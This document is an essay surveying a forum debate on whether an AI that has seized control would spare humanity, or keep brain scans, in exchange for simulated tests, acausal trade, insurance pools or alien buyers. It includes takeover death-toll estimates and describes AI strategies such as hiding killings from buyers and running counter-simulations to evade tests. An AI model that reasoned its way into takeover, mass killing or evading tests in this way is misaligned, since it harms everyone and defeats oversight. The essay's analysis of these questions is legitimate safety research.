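If the AI passes, the operators reveal themselves, ask their own superintelligences to check that the commitment will hold, and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. It can use them as it likes, provided it doesn't torture sentient beings. If it fails, the operators stop it. They may let it keep running for ethical reasons, but it can expect at most a server to run on.

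Suppose an AI that has taken over the real Earth wants paperclips, and let *s* be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *s* and loses one with probability 1 − *s*, so the bargain is worth making if *s* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. This assumes that it would give up only the Earth.

Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI with limited aims, such as surviving or finishing a large but bounded task. It would have to hand power to a successor that it had built to serve humanity, with a safeguard to protect the original AI. In return, the operators would guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it only left people alone on Earth, they would give it a 50 percent chance of continuing. If it harmed people unnecessarily, its chance would be 25 percent at most. An AI that cared only about survival might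 then return the whole universe to humans to raise its odds from 50 percent to 100.

The simulations also raise a moral problem, since they might contain people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer the humans in them to be unconscious imitations or characters played by willing actors from outside. If an AI could detect these substitutes, he would use conscious people but give them an afterlife good enough that they would be glad to have existed.

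### The price list

Matolcsi says how much of his own share of the future he would give up. He admits that the figures are made up and says he would raise them if they proved too low.

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone free on Earth | 10 planets |
| Leaves everyone free and improves the Earth in ways that he approves of and its inhabitants don't really mind | 20 planets |
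| Kills some people during the takeover and leaves the others free | 10 planets, less a share in proportion to the deaths |
| Permanently leaves some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs their uploads | 2 planets at most, if the uploads have experiences like those of living people |
| Stores scans without running them | No price named |

An AI that killed half of humanity while taking over would get five planets, and one that killed nearly everyone would still get two for leaving the survivors free. Matolcsi has in mind improvements such as ending animal suffering without inconveniencing people too much, or providing a pleasant simulated afterlife for anyone who agrees to it.

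He would also bargain over what the AI did with its planets. If the AI most wanted to hunt foxes, he might offer it 30 planets instead of ten on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that couldn't feel. The AI might find them less authentic, but it would have three times as much room to hunt. Matolcsi accepts that the scheme would not restrain AIs that wanted things so terrible that it would be wrong to reward them in any form.

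Ten planets would be poor compensation for an AI that lost three galaxies by waiting a year. Matolcsi gives several reasons why the loss might be smaller. A careful AI would want time to think before launching probes it might not be able to control, and it could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. It might also care little about a few stars at the edge of its territory. If an AI in a simulation minded the delay, the operators could find out how much it expected to lose and promise considerably more. Matolcsi thinks people who want their families to live would easily raise a fraction of one part in ten million of humanity's future resources. He estimates the loss from delay at one part in 100 million a year, so that could cover several years.

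### Why the payers would want living people

Matolcsi would offer little for uploads because of his reasons for offering anything at all. He describes his conscience as a parliament in which different moral views have votes. The utilitarian members, who want the universe to contain as much good as possible, would reject the scheme because it gives up several planets to save one. The members in favour simply don't want his friends and their children to be killed. They also have the most conservative ideas about survival and want people to stay physically alive.

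If other people feel as he does, the descendants of humanity who pay to prevent the killing will disproportionately be those who find it unbearable. Those who see little difference between a person and a program may prefer to spend their planets on something else. This is a good reason to expect human payers to favour living people, but it rests largely on one man's account of his own motives, and it does not apply to an alien who wants humans out of curiosity.

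An AI would have to guess the wishes of those who might reward it without meeting them. Matolcsi thinks it could, because its training would already have taught it to predict which actions people reward. He asks only that it leave people alone to raise their children and improve the world in their own way, which is easier to work out than an ideal future for humanity.

Greenblatt expects other trading partners to care about consent, because he thinks much of the effort to keep humans alive would come from a wish to give them what they want. Many people would regard being uploaded against their will as death, so anyone who wished to respect their preferences would avoid it unless they had no better choice, especially when keeping humans physically alive takes so few extra resources. He would be surprised if whoever offered the most wanted to do something to humans that the humans themselves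 considered about as bad as being killed.

The commenter who had questioned his storage figures was less surprised by this possibility. To the commenter, aliens could want so many different things that their wishes seemed unlikely to match those of people now alive, and they might respect human choices no more than people respect those of trees. The commenter also thought it far from obvious that most people would refuse to be uploaded once they understood their situation, particularly if the alternative were a cramped shelter.

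Someone else pointed out that an AI could make uploads and leave them paused until it met a buyer, which might never happen. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever resumes is effectively dead. But running uploads would take so few resources that he expected an AI to run some of them if it had any motive to. Matolcsi's offer to reward an AI for running uploads would provide one.

### Greenblatt's odds

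Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, and he put the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. He based these figures on estimates of the danger from the AI's industrial expansion, an active desire to kill people, and the takeover itself.

He began with industry, which would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He thought there was an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a small reason, either because it cared slightly about humans or because somebody would reward it for keeping them alive. He then put the chance that a small reason would not be enough at 20 percent, because the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, might be racing against other AIs, or might never get round to such a minor task. These figures give a 68 percent chance that the AI would have a small reason and that it would be enough,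 which he rounded to 70.

He then lowered his estimate of the risk a little, because the AI might want much more strongly to keep people alive or might not want to expand quickly. This left about a 25 percent chance that industry would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

He thought it much less likely that the AI would actively want to kill people, or to change them in a way they would consider as bad as death. Such a desire might arise if training left the AI with strange preferences about humans. He gave this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

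The takeover itself could also be violent. If industry did not cause extinction, Greenblatt expected the fighting to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A small reward for sparing people would do little to prevent these deaths. Matolcsi concedes that an AI in a hurry to seize power would use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, because a few planets are worth nothing compared with the chance to own the universe. He thinks it would refrain only from pointless killing, so it might well bomb the United States but would not bomb Papua New Guinea "just for the heck of it."

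The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent. Greenblatt guessed that about 35 percent of people would die in the other 76 percent of cases, which brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will and they would still object after thinking it over. His 25 percent estimate for extinction therefore includes at least some futures in which the AI keeps a complete record of humanity, such as one where it scans everyone, kills them and stores the scans.

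These are all guesses. Greenblatt called the post low-effort notes on a very speculative subject and regretted that the forum featured it instead of something better. He later became somewhat less hopeful in the comments, and raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent. He kept his estimate for something like extinction at about 25 percent, but said this depended a good deal on what counted.

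Part of his optimism comes from the possibility that the AI would be kind. When a reader asked how much, he attributed perhaps 60 percent of the chance of a small motive to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own feelings. He later gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough about humans to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide an equally strong incentive, but only if the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered it more to do something else. If the AI had no fondness for humans, their survival would depend on those two conditions. The commenter who had compared humans to trees doubted the second condition, and thought even a 10 percent chance was too high for an AI keeping humanity for trade in a way that let people straightforwardly survive.

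## The view that nobody would pay for either

Greenblatt's odds depend on somebody being able to offer the AI enough to make its small sacrifice worthwhile. Soares thinks distant civilizations probably can't, and most of his reasons apply to stored scans as well as to living people. He makes an exception for aliens the AI might one day meet, who could compensate it directly.

### Cooperation without goodwill

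In his 2022 post on decision theory, Soares argued that a rational AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If the host of the two-box game always puts $1 million in the first box, whatever she expects the player to do, an updateless player takes both boxes, because the player gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

People who can't tell whether an AI will keep its promises are like this host. Suppose they have one locked in a computer and think there is a 50 percent chance that it would give them half the universe in return for its freedom. They might let it out because they expect to get a quarter of the universe on average. But they would release a treacherous AI as readily as an honest one, and the treacherous one would keep twice as much. To give the AI a reason to be honest, they would have to understand its mind well enough to tell whether it was, and Soares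 thought that anyone who could do that could build a friendly AI instead.

Those offering the reward in Matolcsi's proposal don't have this problem, because they have already built friendly superintelligences that can do the checking. They also ask for one planet rather than half the universe. Soares overlooked this smaller request when he first replied to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He objected that the AI would do better to take the universe than to settle for a small reward. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI could have the reward and everything except one planet, and Soares withdrew the objection.

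The two then agreed on a test. If humanity survives in 1/X of the branches, by measure, and the survivors devote 1/Y of their resources to the AI's goals, their offer is worth 1/(X × Y) of a universe to an AI that wants as much as possible. The offer is good enough if that exceeds what the AI would lose by sparing people. Greenblatt supposed that evolved life of all kinds controls about 1 percent of the multiverse and would spend a millionth of its resources on saving others. That comes to one part in 100 million, which at Ord's rate would make up for about 55 years of delay.

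Soares doubted that humanity would survive in even close to 1 percent of branches if it had failed in this one. He was willing to assume a 1 percent survival rate for evolved life in general, but not that most of it would spend a millionth of its wealth on strangers instead of its own kin.

### The price of a star

Soares later explained that his figure of 75 quantum coincidences is the point at which survivors could get only a single star for the people who died by trading away their entire universe. If fewer coincidences separate humanity from success, the survivors can get more. The figure is not an estimate of how many coincidences there are or of humanity's chances.

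The share of branches in which humanity survives can differ from the probability someone assigns to its survival. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance may think there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is easy enough for people to manage in nearly every branch, and an 80 percent chance that it is so hard that they manage in almost none. If it is that hard, the few survivors won't be able to help everyone else.

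A payment large enough to buy a star might still be too small to keep people alive. If sparing them delayed the AI by a month, the AI would lose hundreds of billions of stars, or one part in 66 billion of what it could reach. Survivors more than about 36 coincidences away could not make up for that loss even with everything they owned.

The number of coincidences a doomed Earth would need depends on when the branches separated. Soares imagined people who had already seen the sky darken and heard self-replicating factories coming towards them. Almost no branch that split off after that moment would contain survivors. If the split came 50 years earlier, he thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough, because they could change which people were born. For a split in 2024, when he was writing, his best guess was that Earth would need more than 75, but he said he hadn't considered this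 in detail.

The earlier the branches split, however, the less the survivors may see the dead as themselves. Soares watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat and lose. The friend was sad that a different person would get to eat it, even though the two had been the same person a moment before.

### What one person's work can change

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought that Soares's choice of career implied much better odds. Quantum events affect which child a couple conceives, so Soares exists partly by chance. Matolcsi argued that if 50 years of such events could change humanity's prospects by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's whole working life could not change them by more either, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to protect people from malaria.

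Greenblatt estimated how much a few quantum events could change the odds of an AI takeover. He guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the chance of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like Soares existed, so one event could change the odds by one in 10 billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For a split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined using about ten quantum events to spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. As one week of a 20-year career, that would change the odds by about one in 10 trillion.

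Greenblatt admitted that even one in 10 billion would leave the survivors in a weak bargaining position. Giving up everything they had would make up for about six and a half months of delay, and giving up a millionth of it would make up for 17 seconds, although that would still be nearly four million stars.

Soares replied that he worked on the problem because Earth might not be doomed. If it was, his work would probably make almost no difference, but he didn't know which kind of world he was in. Greenblatt acknowledged that his estimate averages over both kinds. The estimate therefore shows that Soares could not consistently expect survivors to be so rare in every world he thought possible, but they might still be that rare in the worlds where people fail. An AI that had taken over would know that its makers had failed. If it took this into account when judging the offer, Soares's lower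 figure would be the relevant one.

### Too many people to save

Soares thought that going further back in history would add more survivors, but that they would also have many more lost populations to save. People whose branch split from this one in the nineteenth century might have built a safe AI, but they would have no special reason to save the humans of this branch rather than countless others.

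Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of survivors to victims matters. Soares's own example, with somewhat different numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose one branch in a billion belongs to a civilization far more competent than Earth's, and the rest fail. The successful civilization could flip 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion lost ones and spend a millionth of its resources on saving it. Every possible sequence of flips occurs in some branch, so every lost civilization is chosen somewhere, and each receives the equivalent of a millionth of a billionth of a universe. That is about 38 million stars, or enough to make up for three minutes of delay.

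This example assumes that the civilization knows which lost worlds really existed, which Soares doubted. Each bit of uncertainty would halve what it could offer a real one. If only one branch in a billion survived, that would account for about 30 halvings. If the survivors were also 50 bits short of knowing whom to save, there would be 80 halvings in total, and they could not buy a star. Soares thought they could easily be 1,000 bits short.

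A commenter raised the same difficulty about the AIs' goals. If it takes 100 bits to describe what an AI wants, there are more than 10³⁰ kinds of AI, and no civilization could give ten planets to each. Matolcsi answered that survivors could again choose at random which kind to reward. An AI whose goal turns up in one takeover in 10³⁰ would then be rewarded in one successful branch in 10³⁰, so it gains on average as long as survivors offer more planets than they ask for.

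### What Soares conceded

Soares gave up his argument about the rescuers' guesswork after his private discussion with Matolcsi, who he said had convinced him of two things.

First, a simulation is just as real even if the simulators are very unsure which worlds exist elsewhere. It exists in their own branch and has its share of that branch's measure.

Second, an AI should accept the simulators' offer even if they guess badly what real AIs want, as long as it can't tell whether it is in a simulation and simulated AIs don't want predictably different things from real ones. Matolcsi illustrated this with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is simulated and the other is real, but not which. If the simulated AI gives up its planet, it gets ten real planets. If the real one does, it just loses a planet. Both should give up their planets,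 even though the simulators have never heard of the real AI or what it wants.

Soares called his own argument that simulators could not concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". He also accepted that he had been wrong to imply that the share of aliens who would help humans because of an agreement, rather than on a whim, was vanishingly small. He still held that the whole arrangement reduces to a sale to nearby aliens, and that people should expect such buyers to do strange things with them rather than nice ones. His concession did not cover his doubts about how much survivors could offer in trade, or about agreements between species to rescue one another.

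### The insurance pool

Greenblatt's main answer to the shortage of human survivors was help from other species. In an insurance pool, civilizations agree, before they know whether they will solve alignment, that those that succeed will use some of their resources to help those that fail. They reach this agreement without communicating.

He described three planets of equal measure, each with a 50 percent chance of an AI takeover. The inhabitants badly want to live and would give up a thousandth of their future resources to survive. If each planet relies on itself, its people have a 50 percent chance of survival. If the planets insure one another and their fates are independent, everyone survives unless all three fail, which raises the chance to 87.5 percent. The agreement excludes any planet that would have kept all its resources if it had won.

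Soares objected that the more competent civilizations would have no reason to join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to share health insurance with people who have never smoked. They might give him money out of kindness, but they would not consider the shared policy fair.

Greenblatt replied that people could join at the age of 10, before any of them had started smoking. He had in mind a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks a player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it thinks she would have paid after tails. A player who has seen tails gains nothing by paying, yet before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Greenblatt thought the puzzle worked just as well if a digit of pi that nobody had checked replaced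 the coin toss. In the same way, civilizations could follow the policy that would have looked best before they worked out how competent they were.

For Soares, this depended on what the player had to ignore. An obscure digit of pi is no use to her, so she loses nothing by acting as if she didn't know it. A civilization would lose a lot by ignoring what it knows about its own competence, because that knowledge is closely tied to how it thinks and plans. He compared the insurance offer to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. A competent civilization would be suspicious and look for better deals. If it contained a few rogues who might have launched a dangerous AI, for example, it could work out what that AI would have wanted and insure itself against that danger. Soares expected some successful civilizations to pay for branches of their own history that had gone wrong,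 but he doubted that much of the payment would reach strangers.

He also expected failures to be closely correlated. An exceptionally well-organized species might be able to solve alignment when no species resembling humanity could. A pool of species like humanity would then be little better than a pool of human branches going back 12,000 years. If the three planets in Greenblatt's example always failed together, insurance would leave their chance of survival at 50 percent.

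But the pool would be useless only if the correlation were extreme. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of worlds where humanity fails, more than one in a thousand civilizations that looked equally competent would keep control of their future. If one in a thousand succeeded and gave up a thousandth of its resources, each of the others would receive about a millionth of a universe, enough to make up for some 5,500 years of delay.

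Soares summarized the proposal with less generous numbers. The winners offer a millionth of their resources, only one civilization in a thousand wins, and the AI demands a thousand times more than it gives up because of distance, transaction costs and competing offers. This leaves a trillionth of a universe for each lost civilization, or about two days of delay. Even that might save people if the AI could shelter them quickly. Soares still thought the insurance payments would affect humans' fate less than nearby buyers or a distant coalition acting out of kindness would. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely to save people than insurance. If there wasn't enough kindness to save them, he guessed that insurance had a 35 percent chance of mattering on his own view of the danger and a 20 percent chance on Soares's.

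### Trading with a partner who may not exist

Another commenter argued that Soares's tiny fractions were wrong, because trading partners might agree to a deal before finding out whether humanity had succeeded anywhere. The deal would be with the aligned AI that humans might have built. If alignment looked 15 percent likely to an outsider who had not yet examined the details, the outsider could value that AI's promises at 15 percent of their full worth, instead of 2⁻⁷⁵.

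Suppose the aligned AI would give an alien civilization ten stars in the branches where the AI existed, in return for one star spent on saving humans where it did not. If the AI has a 15 percent chance of existing, the alien can expect one and a half stars for the one it spends. The alien loses its star if humans failed in every branch, but many similar trades could make up for such losses. The commenter thought aliens would find humans attractive customers because people who badly want insurance will accept terrible terms. The commenter gave a 30 percent chance that some kind of insurance would save a substantial part of humanity, if nothing requiring fewer resources had already done so.

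The deal requires the alien to act as if it didn't know something it could find out, which is what Soares had objected to in the insurance pool. The commenter answered that mature AIs would do the trading, and their ability to think did not depend on how competent their makers had been. For them, whether humans had succeeded might be like a digit of pi they hadn't checked. Soares also objected to trading with partners who might not exist at all, even in a simulation, because if an AI considered offers from everyone who might have existed, humans would be competing with many more bidders.

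### Better uses for a planet

Even survivors with enough resources to trade might prefer to use them differently. In 2022, Soares guessed that a civilization would rather fill a whole universe with worthwhile lives than give half of it to an AI in return for half of the AI's universe, because the exchange would involve transaction costs and people can enjoy things together that they couldn't enjoy apart. A commenter thought this was astronomically wrong. A tiny fraction of a universe would almost satisfy the commenter's own wishes, and two rooms with a trillion people each seemed about as good as one room with two trillion.

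Matolcsi thought people who wanted to pay could do so from their own share. He was also annoyed that anyone would warn parents that AI was about to kill their children and then object to spending a billionth of humanity's future resources on saving those children.

He worried, though, that a million years after a safe outcome, with all his friends alive, ten planets might seem to him too much to give up for one, so he wanted to make a promise now. Another commenter thought the future Matolcsi would have no more reason to keep it than an adult has to keep a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. In the end, he promised only to remember how frightened he had been, and to pay a significant share of his own resources if necessary, unless somebody found a serious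 new objection.

People who wanted to help might still not pay the AI. Soares suggested that distant members of an insurance pool could run rescue simulations instead. This would avoid the transaction costs of dealing with the AI, and working out whom to re-create might be no harder than working out what the AI wanted. The AI would receive nothing, so it would have no reason to keep people alive or store their scans. Habryka was unsure whether he would rather prevent an extinction elsewhere or re-create the Earth as a reserve in his own universe.

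Someone who wants the people on the original Earth to survive would find a rescue simulation a poor substitute. Matolcsi has this preference, though he admitted that it might be incoherent, since branches with a surviving Earth would exist anyway. Soares's answer to such people was that if rescue in a distant simulation seems unreal to those it is meant to save, rewards in a distant universe may seem just as unreal to the AI. He imagined an AI that hears about the insurance, tosses some quantum coins and spares humanity only in a tiny fraction of branches. This objection is weaker than the others. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may care about distant ones for the same reason it cares about nearby ones, and the payers could offer to reward it in proportion to the branches where it spares people.

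### Competing offers

Humans would also have to compete with other AIs. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch that wants to make staples. It offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI will turn its last planet into staples. If the staple AI's branch has more measure than the branch where humans survived, its offer is worth more than a similar offer from the humans.

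Matolcsi expected few such bidders to care about the Earth itself. Many humans would give up a galaxy to save it, but an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would not give up two planets for one. Soares's staple AI is an exception because it especially values having some staples in the other branch. But staples can go on any planet, so a paperclip AI with billions of galaxies could accept the staple AI's offer and still spare the Earth. The two offers would conflict only if the paperclip AI had almost nothing else left. A more serious rival would want the humans themselves, for some purpose of its own. Greenblatt accepted that such a bidder might exist but pointed out that copying uploads takes negligible resources, so an AI could sell copies to one customer and still keep its agreement with another.

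### The AI's own simulations

One commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations. After taking over, it could simulate a great many young AIs that were about to take over, and let them all do as they liked. A young AI that expected this would think it was much more likely to be in one of these simulations than in one run by humans.

Let *p* be the chance that humans win, and suppose they would then run *s* simulations. If *p* is small, the AI can limit the probability its younger self assigns to being tested by humans to *q* by running about *s* × *p* / *q* simulations of its own. For example, if humans had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, the AI could reduce that probability to 1 percent by running 100,000. The commenter thought these simulations could be short and crude, which would make them easy to produce.

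But this doesn't make it any less worthwhile for a paperclip maximizer to spare people. In the example, the young AI has about a 1 percent chance of being in a human simulation, where sparing people earns it ten planets, and about a one in 100,000 chance of being in the real world, where sparing them loses it one. In all other cases its choice makes no difference. Its expected gain is therefore roughly 10,000 times its expected loss, the same ratio as before the extra simulations. To change this, the older AI would have to reward its copies for harming people, and Matolcsi thought it would struggle to outbid humans who valued the Earth far more than one planet. He was less confident about an AI that wanted only to survive, which might conquer the universe and then grant eternal life to every copy of itself.

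The commenter doubted that such an arms race would happen, because a sensible AI would consider how likely humans had been to win and how many paperclips they would offer, however many simulations either side ran. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they might agree to give Bob a share roughly equal to his small chance of winning. The commenter saw no reason why humanity's share should last a billion years rather than a year or an hour. Greenblatt agreed about the size of the share but thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources should be enough to keep people alive. Habryka also considered the simulations a distraction and thought the real proposal was trade between branches.

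### The smaller price of a record

Many of Soares's objections concern how much the survivors could offer, so they are weaker when the AI needs to give up less. Greenblatt thought that once the AI had people's scans, ensuring that somebody eventually ran them in a reasonable way should take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe.

The table shows how many even-odds quantum coincidences away from success humanity could be before survivors could no longer make up for the AI's loss, even by giving up everything. The delays use Ord's rate and ignore rival civilizations. For the archive, the table uses the high estimate of 65 million tonnes of DNA.

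| What the AI gives up | Share of the reachable universe | Coincidences |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay | 1 in 5.5 billion | 32 |
| A month's delay | 1 in 66 billion | 36 |
| A second's delay | 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 57 |
| One star | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 75 |
| Running uploads, at Greenblatt's upper limit | 1 in 10²⁵ | 83 |
| Material for an archive of everyone | about 1 in 10⁴² | 140 |

Survivors far too poor to keep anyone alive could therefore still pay for an archive. So could an insurance pool whose members nearly all fail, or a civilization that has to divide its help among a vast number of lost populations. But if scanning people delayed the AI's expansion by even one second, the limit would fall from 140 coincidences to 57.

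The objection about rescue simulations applies even if the AI would want very little in return for keeping the records. A distant civilization can't collect an archive from a branch it will never reach, and it doesn't need one if it can re-create the dead from its own calculations. It would have a reason to offer the AI something for keeping the archive only if it wanted the AI, or someone the AI later met, to bring those particular people back.

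## What each payer or tester would accept

Almost any payer could fund an archive of scans, but an AI earns nothing by keeping one for a payer that wants something else. Alien buyers would receive whatever the AI had kept and could use it themselves. A distant civilization in an acausal bargain would never receive anything and would be paying to improve another world. Simulators would already have everything in the simulation on their own machines and would be rewarding the AI's conduct. Soares, Greenblatt and Matolcsi mostly discuss these payers together, so these distinctions go further than theirs.

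### Alien buyers

A record is enough for an alien who wants what it contains. A biologist could study how the scanned people differed from other evolved species, and a collector could run a few of the scans for company. Rescuers could run all of them, or grow new bodies for them if their technology allowed it. These buyers would pay no less for scans of people who had died 50 million years earlier, unless they objected to the killing itself.

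Some buyers would rather have living people than scans, but this preference alone would not keep anyone alive. Suppose a buyer offers 1,000 units of resources for a living population and 500 for an archive. If the AI can turn the archive into a living population for 10 units when the buyer arrives, it nets 990 without having spared anybody. This is an inference from Soares's scenario, not part of it, but an AI that could scan every brain on Earth might well learn to make living people from the scans.

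The higher price protects the original people only if the buyer cares whether their lives were interrupted and can find out. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom's work on the preferences of advanced civilizations, suggests that civilizations may meet only at the borders of their territories, where commitments about what happens deep inside are hard to verify. Any norms between them might therefore cover only what each can check at the border. If the border is 50 million light-years from Earth, the AI could easily hide what it had done on Earth. The buyer might still find out if it could read the AI's mind, as FairBot reads the code of other programs.

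A buyer that objected to killing would also have trouble setting a price for an archive of scans. If the AI must give up 600 units more to keep people alive than to keep an archive, and the buyer offers 1,000 for living people, the AI will spare them only if it expects less than 400 for the archive. But a buyer that finds only an archive might pay 900 for it, because buying it is then the only way to help the people in it. An AI that foresees this will kill everyone. To prevent that, the buyer needs a reputation for refusing purchases it would like to make, just as the player in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem needs a reputation for leaving the $1,000 behind.

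The buyers may not object to an AI having overthrown its makers. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* predicts that an AI spreading from Earth would eventually meet other AIs, and leaves open whether they would cooperate or fight. An alien AI that had overthrown its own makers would be unlikely to support a rule against it, though it might still want human scans for the information in them. Greenblatt mentions a worse kind of buyer, one that pays to have humans harmed as a threat against somebody who cares about them. Scans would be as useful to that buyer as to one who wanted to rescue the humans.

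### What distant civilizations value

By definition, partners in acausal trade can never collect an archive, so they would value one only if they wanted it to exist or expected somebody to run it. It is harder to say what they would want to exist.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) tried to work out what agents elsewhere in the multiverse value. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which extends the twins' prisoner's dilemma to 20 people who think alike. Each gets $38 if they all help one another, but only $5 if they all look after themselves.

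Oesterheld thinks that civilizations out of contact with one another are in similar positions and would do best if each pursued the same compromise between all their values. A civilization might then help another that could never help it, because it might itself be helped by civilizations it could never repay. Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to the idea, still recommends Oesterheld's paper as the best resource on it.

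An AI cooperating in this way would need to know only a partner's far values, which concern places and times remote from the partner. Oesterheld distinguishes these from near values, such as how people want their friends to treat one another. A civilization that cares only about its own citizens or its own good behaviour can't benefit from events on a distant Earth. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* makes the stronger assumption that partners would care mainly about their effects beyond the region they can reach, if those effects could be large enough.

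#### Partners who object to killing

Many people have moral rules about their own conduct but can also care about what happens in distant worlds. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 23.6 percent described their ethics as consequentialist, meaning that they judge acts by their results, while 44.1 percent put duty or character first. He points out that most people who refuse to kill also want fewer murders, whoever commits them. That wish is about results, and it can extend to other worlds.

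A partner with this wish would want the trade to prevent the killing. By the partner's standards, an AI that scanned everyone to death would have committed more than eight billion murders, and the archive would not reduce that number, even if the AI later ran every scan. This applies Oesterheld's point to scans of the dead, which he doesn't discuss. Partners who also care about welfare might give the AI some credit for reviving the victims.

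Humans' own wishes would probably count too. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many evolved aliens care about satisfying the preferences of others, at least of innocent beings who could return a favour. He also expects a compromise among many civilizations to favour concerns that most of them share, such as justice, welfare and freedom, over loyalties found in only one. An AI that wanted to please as many of these partners as possible could ask the people in its power what they wanted, and most would ask to go on living. It would not have to identify any particular partner to do this.

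The AI might answer that people would choose differently if they knew more. Oesterheld gives the example of a thirsty woman who wants to drink a glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned. Most people would say she should not have it, because she would not want it if she knew. An AI could likewise claim that people who understood minds as well as it does would be content to be scans. Oesterheld warns against this kind of reasoning, which he calls "superrationalizing". He imagines a mother who decides that everyone would prefer her son to all other children if only they spent enough time with him. He proposes correcting people's wishes only in ways they would themselves approve of, though he admits that it is very hard to learn what those ways are.

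A little experimental evidence about far values comes from Paul Bain and colleagues, whose work Oesterheld describes. They asked people what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, governments legalized marijuana or slowed climate change. Participants also predicted effects on crime, poverty, technology and people's competence, but only the prediction that a policy would make people more caring and moral reliably went with support for it. If distant partners judge other worlds in this way, they have a reason to prefer a living population, whose members can be kind to one another, to an archive. Oesterheld cautions that participants may have treated kindness as a sign of general welfare, that such studies often fail to replicate, and that opinions about 2050 may not carry over to aliens.

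#### Partners who might accept a record

The best case for an archive that nobody runs is that some partners might value it as heritage. Many people want to preserve the art and traditions of cultures they don't belong to, and Oesterheld thinks this may be true elsewhere. He also thinks this preference is usually weak and gives way when it conflicts with other preferences. Few people would continue human sacrifice for the sake of tradition, and his impression is that most people in Western countries would abolish bullfighting. A partner with this preference might give an AI a little for saving humanity's books and genomes, but if it also cared about human lives, it would give more to prevent the killing.

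Knowledge is a less promising motive for acausal partners than for alien buyers. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of mathematicians who want as many interesting results as possible to be known. Once one of them knows a proof, another copy elsewhere adds nothing. A partner that valued knowledge of humanity in the same way would have little use for an archive on a lost Earth if people survived in another branch. The survivors' libraries and bodies would already contain most of what there was to know about the species, so the archive would add only the details of particular lives.

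Partners could disagree just as sharply about uploads. In another of Oesterheld's examples, aliens called Namuhs care only about their own species and disregard even simulated Namuhs. A civilization of human descendants with equally strict views would pay for living humans but not for uploads. However, Oesterheld also considers it possible that most cooperators are AIs or uploads. A civilization of uploads would presumably not see running on a computer as a kind of death, and might pay as much for uploads as for people with bodies. It would have less reason to pay for scans that nobody ran, since its own members would not want to be switched off.

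Partners could also refuse to deal with an AI that did as little as possible to satisfy them. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* wrote that anyone who tries to exploit evidential cooperation automatically drops out of the set of partners, which contains only those who honestly try to work out what it requires and do it. An AI that killed everyone and kept the scans in the hope that somebody would count this as preservation might be excluded this way. The commenter wasn't discussing such a case, and partners who saw nothing wrong with scanning wouldn't object.

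Finnveden's best guess in *Implications of ECL* is that accepting evidential cooperation makes helping civilizations of evolved aliens 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, though this depends on his intuition that people would care a bit about alien values anyway. If aliens reasoned the same way about humans, one that would have given up two planets to save a strange species might give up between three and 20. In Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, the benefit of helping a random civilization depends on how far its values overlap with the helper's. Partners whose values overlap with those of humans would tend to share human opinions about being scanned to death. Partners with very different values might accept an archive, but they would have less reason to spend resources on anything to do with humans.

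#### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) suggests that the most powerful civilizations, simulators and perhaps gods may share something like a set of norms. He calls them the cosmic host and argues that people should build AI that would be a good citizen among them. He also thinks it may be objectionable to promote only the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, or to insist that human norms prevail.

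Even so, an AI that wanted the host's approval would have reasons to be careful with people. Bostrom writes that the host might care about the welfare of individuals in regions it doesn't control, and about the choices they make there. He adds that its norms might cover the path to an outcome as well as the outcome. If they did, and an AI killed everyone and later ran their scans, even a flourishing population of uploads might not excuse the killing. Bostrom doesn't apply his argument to this case.

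But he also finds it unclear how often digital minds "die", because many that have stopped running might be preserved in a form that allows somebody to restart or exactly recreate them. A host that took this view might extend it to scanned humans and regard their time in the archive as a long pause. It would presumably want to know who would restart them and when.

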